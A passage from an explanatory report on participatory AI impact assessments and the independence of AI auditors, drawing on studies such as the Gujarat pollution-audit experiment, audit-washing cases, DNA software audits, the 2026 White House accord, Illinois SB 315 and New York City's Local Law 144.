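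The Ada Lovelace Institute's model, published in 2022, gives patients a more definite role. Developers who want medical images from the National Health Service first write an assessment of their system's likely effects. They then discuss it with patients and members of the public at a workshop, revise it and submit it to the committee that controls access to the data. Patients have no vote, but the committee can withhold the data the developer needs.

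HUDERIA has four elements: an analysis of the system's context, engagement with stakeholders, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan for reducing them. Engaging stakeholders is meant to reveal who might be affected and to check the organisation's own ideas about harms. The method isn't legally binding, and organisations can choose which parts to use. The Council of Europe is still adding detail. According to its *HUDERIA Model* (2026), ministers' representatives approved supporting material for the context analysis in February 2026.

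The EU requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to carry out its assessment when they use certain high-risk systems. Some other private deployers must do so too, such as those that use AI to judge creditworthiness. If the invented city were in the EU, it would probably have to assess its fraud model. Article 27 doesn't require deployers to consult anyone affected, although the Act's introductory text suggests that they could.

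These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the category of systems Article 27 covers. The amended law also lets deployers refer to, or copy from, an existing data protection assessment, and requires the EU's AI Office to write a template questionnaire. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, warns that deployers could use cross-references as a shortcut and narrow the assessment to data protection. In the city, an assessment narrowed this way might explain how the office stores the warehouse worker's data without mentioning that the worker has stopped reporting changes.

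### An assessment before there was a model

In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) consulted residents of Los Angeles County about an AI tool before anyone had built it. The proposed smartphone app would estimate a property's wildfire risk from the resident's photographs and other data. Fires in January 2025 had destroyed more than 16,000 structures in the county, sometimes burning one house and sparing the next. The researchers had only sketches of eight screens. One showed an invented score of 72 out of 100, give or take 10, with advice such as trimming shrubs.

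Seven residents attended a 90-minute online town hall on 10 December 2025. The meeting alternated presentations with three parts of a survey and four discussions of about eight minutes each. Another 23 people watched a recording of the presentations and completed the same survey by mid-March 2026. All 30 were offered a $20 gift card.

Two-thirds of respondents said they would be likely to use the app. On five-point scales, they rated the usefulness of the score higher (3.87 on average) than their comfort with the visual assessment (3.30). At the town hall, participants named risks that a photograph of one property would miss, including wind, vacant lots and neighbours who don't maintain their land.

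Hosseini and colleagues sorted the findings under nine values, such as privacy and fairness across neighbourhoods. For each value, they wrote design requirements and described what might happen if developers ignored them.

| What participants reported | What the app should do |
|---|---|
| 18 of 28 were concerned about privacy or data security | Explain how it will use, store and delete photographs before anyone uploads them, and let residents delete their own |
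| One feared that it might sell information to insurers, while some hoped it could help them keep their insurance | Stay separate from insurers by default, but let residents export their own records |
| 19 of 29 said cost might stop them from following its advice, and 11 mentioned property restrictions | List free and cheap measures first, and adapt the advice for renters |
| Some didn't understand what "72/100" meant | Show a colour, a number and a label together, and mark on the photograph what affected the score |
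| Some linked fairness to conditions on neighbouring land | Explain which shared conditions count, and test the app in different neighbourhoods before claiming that it is fair |

The insurance requirement shows that a useful finding can need little evidence. Insurers could misuse the data however many residents thought of it, and keeping the app separate is easier before developers have designed its data storage. Estimating the percentage of residents who share a concern takes much more evidence. Even if the 28 people who answered the privacy question had been a random sample, the share of residents with the same concern could range from about 45% to 80%. They were volunteers, so the true share could also lie outside that range.

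The study's largest gap is in who took part. The researchers had specifically encouraged people from Altadena, Pasadena and Pacific Palisades to join, since the fires there had prompted the project, but only three of the 30 participants lived in Pasadena and none lived in the other two. Only five had ever experienced a wildfire evacuation, damage or a similar direct impact. About 77% rated the app as fair across neighbourhoods when it was only a proposal, and none of them came from Altadena, where the fire damaged historically Black neighbourhoods.

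At the town hall, the visual assessment also appeared under the heading "Solution". None of the survey's 31 questions asked whether residents would prefer something else, such as a grant for a fire-resistant roof. A grant might have been popular, because cost was the most common barrier and only one person doubted that the recommended measures would work. In 1969, Arnstein criticised surveys about playgrounds for the same omission.

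Residents influenced the requirements but didn't write or approve them. The researchers did the sorting and drafting, and they plan to refine the results with residents and a working prototype. Their table at least lets an outsider check later whether the app met each requirement. Hosseini and colleagues say the next step is to involve people in the three communities they had hoped to reach.

### Audits that users lead

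In some audits, users decide what to test. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, studied four cases using 17,984 tweets. The best known began in September 2020, when a doctoral student, Colin Madland, posted a photograph of himself with a Black colleague. Twitter's automatic preview showed Madland and cropped out the colleague, even after Madland swapped their positions. Without a central organiser, other users then ran a paired test by making tall images with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other, then reversing them. The preview appeared to favour McConnell either way.

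Li and colleagues found that tweets played five roles in the audits. Some proposed explanations, some supplied evidence, and others spread the word, added context or expressed anger. They think that spreading the word and expressing anger were especially important in getting companies and authorities to respond. Twitter dropped the cropping algorithm in May 2021.

Users' tweets couldn't show how often Twitter's cropping algorithm favoured white faces, because people are more likely to post a striking failure than an unremarkable crop. The tweets prompted Yee and colleagues to measure the differences between groups. In another case, the Apple Card often gave husbands much higher credit limits than their wives. Couples could discover this by comparing limits, but they couldn't rule out that Apple's bank had used some difference in their credit histories.

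The workshop in *Queering the Audits* was more organised. At a 2025 AI conference, 16 queer participants split into four groups, each considering a different type of system: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a chatbot funded by advertising, a filter for sexual images, and the work of labelling hateful posts. Each group had 30 minutes to list harms under four headings. "Content" covered what a system produces, "conduct" the behaviour it enables, "contact" the connections it creates or breaks, and "contract" the terms on which people use it.

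This was closer to a participatory risk assessment than to an audit, because the participants didn't test a working product. Their answers went beyond error rates. The group with the image filter asked who had defined "sexually explicit", and pointed out that creators who can't find out the definition learn to censor themselves. The therapy group worried that a chatbot would flatter users when a therapist would challenge them. But it noted that a chatbot might be worth the risk for someone who can't safely see a therapist, which a list of harms would have left out.

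Pranav and colleagues didn't compare the workshop with a technical audit of the same systems, so they say the workshop can't show that community members find harms which technical audits miss. All the participants had a background in AI, and queer teenagers who use a therapy chatbot might have raised different problems.

Crowds can also help to set priorities. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents invented personas of different races, genders and political views, then had them make everyday choices. The researchers kept 506 cases in which choices differed between groups, on subjects from ordering lunch to caring for a feverish child. They were looking for such cases and rewrote scenarios that showed no difference, so the number doesn't indicate how common bias is.

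They then showed 306 of the cases to 500 American adults, two at a time, and asked which one more deserved a review for bias. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed 52.9% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance and about what you would see if people typically split 62 to 38 on a pair. Over 8,010 comparisons, these weak preferences still produced a partial ranking, in which 70 cases stood out as higher or lower priority, compared with about 17 expected by chance.

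People gave priority to cases with higher stakes and to those in which every agent in a group made the same choice. The size of the disparity made a clear difference only in cases about politics, so an auditor who ranked the cases by size alone would have produced a different list.

But participants also tended to accept stereotypes they already believed. In one case, female agents were more likely than male ones to sound an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this portrayed women as scared, while another thought it "definitely fits". Cases about gender received the lowest priority overall. One, in which every non-binary agent made its own name tag instead of taking a printed one, ranked 276th out of 306. Alexander and colleagues therefore recommend keeping dissenting views alongside the ranking and deliberately including people from the groups the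 agents portray. The crowd had a narrower role than the Twitter users, since the researchers had already chosen the groups and found the cases.

### What participants' evidence supports

Participants can establish that a harm exists or is plausible enough to investigate. One claimant with a suspension letter and an eviction notice is enough reason for the city to add eviction to its list. A harm that is new to the organisers may already be known to others, and as Pranav and colleagues admit, only a comparison with other methods could show that none of them would have found it.

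Participants can also supply local facts, though someone may need to check them. A resident at the Los Angeles town hall had heard that eucalyptus trees burn more readily because of their oil. A fire scientist could check that claim, but residents are more likely to know which vacant lots are full of dry brush.

Participants have a kind of authority that an auditor lacks in judging which harms matter most, because they will live with the consequences. Their authority is strongest when they judge harms to themselves. The crowd that ranked the AI agents was often judging portrayals of other people, and some members relied on stereotypes. Even claimants may disagree, and the city would still have to weigh their losses against the public money lost to fraud.

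Participants can say whether they want a system at all, as long as the organisers offer refusal as an option. A claimant may accept that the model is accurate and still object to the city scoring every household for fraud. Improving the model wouldn't resolve this objection. Amsterdam's advisory council on welfare raised the same objection to a real model. But if two-thirds of a small group say they would use an app, that is weak evidence that a county wants it, and people who like a sketch may not like the finished product.

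A workshop doesn't show how often a harm occurs. If 12 of 15 claimants at a workshop have had their payments stopped, the charity may simply have invited people with complaints. To estimate the rate, the city would have to count suspensions in its records or survey a random sample. A larger workshop that recruited people in the same way would have the same problem.

Participants usually can't establish causes either. The warehouse worker's friends may be wrong that reporting a change of hours raises a household's score. An auditor could test this by submitting the same household three times, with zero, four and 12 reported changes. If the score stayed the same, the friends would be wrong. But the worker would still have stopped reporting changes because of what they said, so the city would need to correct the rumour rather than the model.

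Participants also can't speak for people who were absent. A tenants' representative may know many tenants without having asked them about the model, and people who lost their homes after a suspension may be the hardest to invite. Organisers can reduce this problem by publishing who attended and who didn't, then looking for the missing groups. The Los Angeles study at least showed that Altadena residents were absent.

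### AI agents in place of people

Some organisations now use AI to suggest risks. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) mentions several commercial products that do this, including one used by the European Commission. This is attractive because organisations don't have to recruit or pay AI agents, which can produce a long list of risks in minutes.

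Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, tested a more elaborate method on AI companions, which are chatbots that people talk to as friends. They gave language-model agents roles such as developer or regulator and had each one suggest others who might be affected. The program linked the agents into a network, and the agents passed risks to one another along its links. The program could then rank a risk higher if it came from agents, such as a parent or a clinical pharmacist, that connected otherwise separate groups.

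To see whether the results helped people, Zhou and colleagues recruited 40 young chatbot users, most from non-Western backgrounds, in 11 teams. Five teams started with risks that AI practitioners had listed, and six started with the same number of risks from the agents. Every team then worked outwards from the companion chatbot, asking at each stage what would happen next. The teams with the practitioners' risks listed an average of 15.6 consequences, and those with the agents' risks listed 21.1. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference was in later ones.

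This is encouraging, but the experiment had only 11 teams. No team started without a list, so the agents' risks may have helped people think, or the practitioners' risks may have held them back. The experiment counted and categorised the teams' risks but did not check whether they were realistic.

Another result in the same paper is a better guide to whether agents could replace people. Practitioners at earlier workshops had named 244 risks. Zhou and colleagues looked for each of these in the lists from their agents and from two simpler AI methods, and found no match for 136 of them (56%). The quality ratings used only the matched risks, so the risks rated highly for novelty were ones that people had also thought of.

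Simulated people may also be less varied than real ones. In the study by Alexander and colleagues, each group had 20 agents with different personalities and backgrounds, yet in 48.6% of cases every agent in at least one group made the same choice. A panel of simulated lone parents could therefore agree on something that divides real lone parents, and an official reading the results couldn't tell.

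Even with better models, a simulated claimant would have no payments to lose, so its agreement to a six-week stop wouldn't count as anyone's consent. It also couldn't return to the council a year later and ask why nothing has changed. Zhou and colleagues say that organisations must not give auditors or regulators the agents' output as a substitute for evidence from real stakeholders. They intend the method for preparation, including finding out whom to invite. In the invented city, for example, an agent might suggest speaking to school staff who notice when a family's payments stop. It would be safer to let claimants speak before showing them the agents' list, since the list might steer what they say.

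## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor?

The invented city's council committee wants a yearly audit of the fraud model and tells the vendor to arrange it. The vendor finds a firm that charges £30,000 an audit. If the firm reports that the model flags honest lone parents three times as often as other honest claimants, the vendor might lose its contract with the city and would probably hire another firm the following year. If the report is favourable, the firm can expect to keep the work. Over five years, an unwelcome finding in the first year could cost the firm £120,000 in fees for the remaining four audits.

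The firm could please the vendor without lying. It could agree to compare only women with men, and report that the model flags honest women about one and a half times as often as honest men. It could also test too few households to find a significant gap, or let the vendor soften a draft. The committee would receive a report by an outside firm and have no easy way to tell what the vendor had influenced.

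A conflict of interest arises whenever a company chooses, pays and can replace its own auditor. Most of the evidence on how much it matters comes from industries that have relied on audits for decades.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires a private firm, which visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and sends its report to the plant and the state regulator. Plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable, despite seemingly strict safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

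*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the regulator to test a different arrangement. The researchers randomly moved 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 as they were.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
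| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000 |

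Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the usual system, where the auditors didn't know their readings might be checked. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for suspended particles in the air, but the colleges found 59% of them above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The price of an audit helps to explain the difference. Taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors who charged 24,000 had probably not taken them.

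Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings under the usual system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants under the reform, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from the reform attracting more honest firms.

Pollution was also lower under the reform, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The largest reductions were at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

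The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could have taken both the higher fee and a side payment from the plant. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors win business, despite the re-checks. And even with random assignment, the old price would not have covered the cost of the measurements. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that linking pay to accuracy in the second year helped by itself.

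The reform didn't eliminate false reports. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, while the colleges found only 14% in that range. Each year, 30% of the plants under the reform filed no audit, about the same as before.

### What carries over to AI

AI auditors also have an incentive to please the client, because it comes from the way companies hire auditors and has little to do with pollution. The original safeguards, certification and a three-year limit, did little good when nobody repeated the measurements, and they would do little good in AI audits under the same conditions.

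Re-checks would be harder to copy in AI audits. The colleges sampled the same outlets by the same methods, typically ten days after the auditor, and compared the results with a numerical limit. A developer might have changed the model within ten days, and there is often no agreed limit for a dangerous ability. But a second team could repeat part of an audit if the developer kept the version that the auditor tested. If each result had a 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who had falsified ten results would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them re-checked. Repeating the tests wouldn't reveal that the auditor had left out an important test.

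Random assignment works best when there are many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and most of the plants were textile factories. Far fewer organisations can test the most capable AI models, and some specialise in particular risks. A regulator could still choose among them at random, but the same auditor would soon return to the same developer.

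The fall in pollution is the result least certain to carry over to AI audits, because it depended on a regulator that could close a factory. If an AI auditor reported honestly to a body without such powers, the developer might change nothing. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

### Accountants, garages and hospitals

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in finance, health care, environmental protection and other fields, mostly in the United States, to draw lessons for AI policy. All the systems gave auditors access to confidential information, and nearly all had specific standards. Wherever companies chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors needed accreditation. The researchers warn that a commissioned audit may be no different in practice from an internal one if the company also sets the scope,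 controls access and has few obligations afterwards.

The best-known audit failure in finance is that of Enron, an energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from Enron and feared losing a lucrative client. In 2002 the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the auditors of public companies. According to a study that Raji and colleagues cite, auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not. The second group mostly audited foreign companies, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

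Car inspections are a simpler example. Drivers are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that fails their car, and stations with more services to sell are more likely to pass cars that should fail. But the evidence on selling other services is mixed. One study found that selling them could lower the quality of routine financial audits but had no effect on expert reports for companies facing a takeover.

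Familiarity can also make auditors lenient. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supply-chain audits found that inspectors went easier on businesses they had inspected before. Rotating auditors could help, but studies of rotation have had mixed results because a new auditor has to learn how the company works. That could take a lot of effort in AI, where even the reviewers of the Hugging Face incident needed two return visits to fill gaps in their evidence.

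Health inspections show why it matters whether an audit is announced. Patients at 205 English hospitals reported cleaner wards during inspection periods, and unannounced visits to nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care than announced ones. An AI auditor can test a public chatbot without warning, but needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

Raji and colleagues found similar weaknesses in two audits of hiring software. Pymetrics, a vendor, helped decide which questions its auditors would ask. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, commissioned an audit that covered the documents for one of its assessments but did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue also required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report.

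### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using a weak or irrelevant audit to make a system look trustworthy. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu compare it to greenwashing, in which a company takes trivial steps and gains a reputation for protecting the environment. They argue that a poor audit can be worse than none because it may excuse the harm it was supposed to reduce.

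An accurate result can serve this purpose if the audit tested the wrong thing. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups", based on a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this did not address the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview had obtained its photographs of faces.

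A company may also help to set the standard it is audited against. After privacy violations, the US Federal Trade Commission often requires a company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. Goodman and Trehu explain that such an assessment measures the company against its own goals, which makes it less rigorous than an audit against an outside standard. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which it had lost several court rulings, including some in which it appeared to have broken federal wiretapping law.

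The risk remains even when auditors are honest. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit. In their final report in 2020, the auditors called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would adopt more of their proposals, but not all. Goodman and Trehu accept that the auditors were independent. But nobody had set a standard for failure, and nobody could make the company act on the findings.

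### DNA software that could pass its audits

A published standard may demand too little to prevent this. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a standard for auditing probabilistic genotyping software, which American crime laboratories use when a sample may contain DNA from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not.

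Each laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases. A central purpose is to find out which kinds of sample the software can handle reliably. Federal courts have excluded results from samples outside the range the laboratory had tested. At least one court has also counted compliance with recognised standards in favour of admitting the evidence, which gives laboratories a reason to claim compliance.

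Jin and colleagues compared five audit reports with the 2020 standard ASB 018. They read its wording as permissively as possible and found that all five could count as compliant. The board that wrote the standard had not explicitly stated its goals, so the researchers inferred them from the standard and its accompanying factsheet. The reports fell short of these goals at every stage, from choosing what to test to documenting the results.

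| What the standard aims for | What some or all of the audits did |
|---|---|
| Test the software together with the analyst who uses it | Two gave the software the true number of people in each sample, which an analyst would have to estimate |
| Decide in advance what performance is acceptable | One reported missing true contributors up to 16% of the time and concluded that the software performed "as expected" |
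| Test enough samples | One measured the consistency of repeated results on a single four-person sample, while another used eight samples of two to five people |
| Set limits on use | None used the failures it found to rule out any type of sample |

The first gap could matter a great deal in court. Analysts at New York City's laboratory underestimated the number of people in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several of the software's false negatives came from such samples. An audit that gives the software the right number will therefore miss some of the errors in real cases.

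Much of the problem came from the standard's wording. It directed laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of miscounting the people in a sample, but it didn't require them to measure how miscounting affected accuracy or specify who had to do the work. In Colorado, according to the laboratory's memo, the software's developer, ESR, submitted the audit's summary and data. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that ESR may have done part or all of the audit.

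The study is better evidence of what the standard allows than of what laboratories usually do. All five reports concerned one program, STRmix, and the researchers estimate that around 100 such reports exist. Laboratories had completed three of the five before the standard existed, and only one included a claim of compliance. But if audits that predate a standard can satisfy it, laboratories may not have to change much to comply. A stricter reader might fail some of the reports. The standard's wording leaves that choice to the reader, which is a weakness.

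### Who carries the burden

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected more broadly in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) that relying on audits puts the burden of holding companies to account on those with the fewest resources. An outside auditor has to suspect a problem, find the money to investigate it, and prove it while the company keeps using the system.

The auditor may also face legal pressure from the company. Raji and colleagues report that researchers at New York University received a cease-and-desist letter over their study of Facebook's advertising, that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and that Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. People harmed by a system often lack the evidence or technical vocabulary to interest an auditor. Waiting for complaints before starting an audit could make this worse, since residents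 of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems such as damaged streets to their city.

Supporters of audits think better design can relieve the public of the burden of investigating AI systems. Goodman and Trehu argue that auditors can do this on the public's behalf, so that people don't have to rely on companies' own explanations. Raji and colleagues accept much of the criticism of current practice, and suggest a central fund to pay auditors and a national system for reporting harms, with special efforts to hear from people who rarely complain.

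These replies depend on changes that most audit schemes have not yet made. A law that makes a developer pay for its own audit spares the public the cost, but it may still leave people affected by the system with no say in what the auditor examines.

### The White House accord

Developers of the most capable models are now arranging audits under a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (SpaceX now represents xAI in the agreement.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

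1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the response.

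The fourth layer could give the internal team some protection from managers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends the same arrangement, in which internal auditors report directly to the board and complement outside evaluations.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies set for these commitments in December.

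| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The auditor also has no deadline for finishing.

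The accord leaves open what independence means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules on qualifications, but the evidence from finance and car testing supports the concern. Desai's main proposals, which include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews, would still let developers choose and pay their auditors.

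The audit's scope is almost as open. An auditor could read a company's policies, test its latest model or examine how staff use models internally, and each could count as assessing the controls. In Mascellino's description of the four layers, the auditor's findings go to the board and no one has to publish them. The accord also creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, so a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment at most.

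### Illinois and its neighbours in regulation

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed in July 2026. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act and their internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

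California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires developers to commission an independent audit. The law firm Akerman notes that neither state has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks.

In Illinois, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. In the version engrossed before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, such as a bonus for a favourable report. These rules wouldn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year, and the audit provisions don't limit how long it may keep a lenient one.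 They also don't say whether a separate consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

The engrossed text gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe the methods, any conflicts of interest and any material failure to comply.

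The more serious limit is that the auditor checks each developer against a framework the developer wrote itself, including the thresholds for deciding when a model could pose a catastrophic risk. An auditor could confirm that a developer kept its promises even if the promises were too weak, much as Google's assessors measured it against its own goals. The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it would not cover the invented city's fraud model, however many families the model harmed.

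Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The larger penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a smaller share for larger companies. An audit that costs several million dollars might cost more than the fine for skipping it once.

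Compared with the reform in Gujarat, both American schemes leave the original conflict of interest mostly in place.

| | Gujarat reform | White House accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, by lot | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | A central pool | The developer | The developer |
| Who repeats the auditor's tests | Engineering colleges | Nobody specified | Nobody specified |
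| Who receives the report | The plant and the regulator | A committee of the board | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy |
| Strongest sanction for the audited company | Closure | Embarrassment | A fine of up to $3 million per violation |

### Which remedies would help

Accreditation is the easiest remedy to introduce, and it would keep out firms that lack the skills to test a model, but it would do less to keep auditors honest. Gujarat's auditors were certified professionals, but they reported false readings until someone checked their work. Strict entry rules could also exclude the journalists, academics and campaigners who have exposed many of the known flaws in AI systems. A regulator could avoid this by requiring accreditation only for audits required by law.

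An oversight board could supply the missing checks. Raji and colleagues propose one modelled on the American accounting board. It could forbid auditors from selling other services to their clients, decide whether they must rotate, and discipline those who break the rules. To copy the most useful part of the Gujarat reform, it would also need the power to repeat a sample of each auditor's tests, which requires access to the models. Accounting inspectors can learn a lot from an auditor's files, but an AI auditor's files alone wouldn't show whether a model still behaves as reported.

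Random assignment deals with the conflict most directly, though the evidence for it comes from a package that also included re-checks and better pay. There are few qualified AI auditors, and once a regulator had excluded those with ties to the developer and those without the right expertise, only one or two might be left. The regulator could instead choose the auditor itself, which would remove the reward for leniency as long as developers had no influence over the choice. Funding this need not be difficult, since Illinois already lets its emergency management agency charge large developers fees for the cost of running the Act, and legislators could extend those fees to cover auditors.

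Making auditors liable for false or careless reports deters them only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from a false report. Suppose a favourable report is worth $2 million to an auditor in future work. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million if the chance of detection were 1%, which is more than many firms could pay, but only $10 million if the chance were 20%. Liability therefore works much better alongside re-checks, which raise the chance of detection. Liability could also lead auditors to accept only narrow questions that they can answer safely, unless someone else sets the scope.

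Public reports let outsiders judge the auditors. Jin and colleagues could examine the DNA audits only because a few laboratories had put their reports in a voluntary database. But auditors may soften the wording of a public report if they know that the client fears bad publicity. METR admitted feeling this pressure in the Hugging Face review. The pressure would be weaker if the client couldn't replace the auditors. Outsiders also need to know which companies had to publish a report, and they can't tell under New York City's law on hiring tools.

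## What happened when New York City required bias audits of hiring tools?

Under New York City's law, each employer decides whether its software needs an audit, so outsiders who find no report can't tell whether one was required. New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, and several research teams have studied what employers did.

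### Which tools the law covers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP says in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law applies to jobs at an office in the city, including remote jobs attached to one. A tool used only to choose whom to interview can need an audit, but a tool used to find people who haven't applied does not.

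The audit requirement applies only to tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrowly defines that phrase to cover only cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's.

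Two employers could therefore buy the same résumé scorer and have different duties. An employer that interviews the 50 applicants with the highest scores needs an audit. One that gives the score and a recruiter's rating equal weight does not, because neither criterion outweighs the other. Someone who applies to both companies cannot see this difference.

The law places no duty on vendors, many of which are outside the city's jurisdiction. Employers must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using a tool on them. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but under DCWP's rule employers don't have to provide one.

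The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. At $1,500 a day, a year of unlawful use would cost $547,500.

### A ratio with no pass mark

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios by dividing each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor instead uses the "scoring rate", the share of a group scoring above the median of all applicants. A full audit in DCWP's example has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two.

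Local Law 144 uses the same arithmetic as the four-fifths rule but doesn't adopt its 0.8 threshold or set another. DCWP says the law doesn't require any specific action based on the audit's results, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

In one of the rule's examples, an invented employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. Such ratios are also fragile. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so the ratio would rise to 0.44 if one more of them scored above the median.

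The median can hide a disparity too. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and they are 15 men and 5 women, women are interviewed at 0.33 times the rate of men. The law doesn't require the auditor to report this second ratio.

### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

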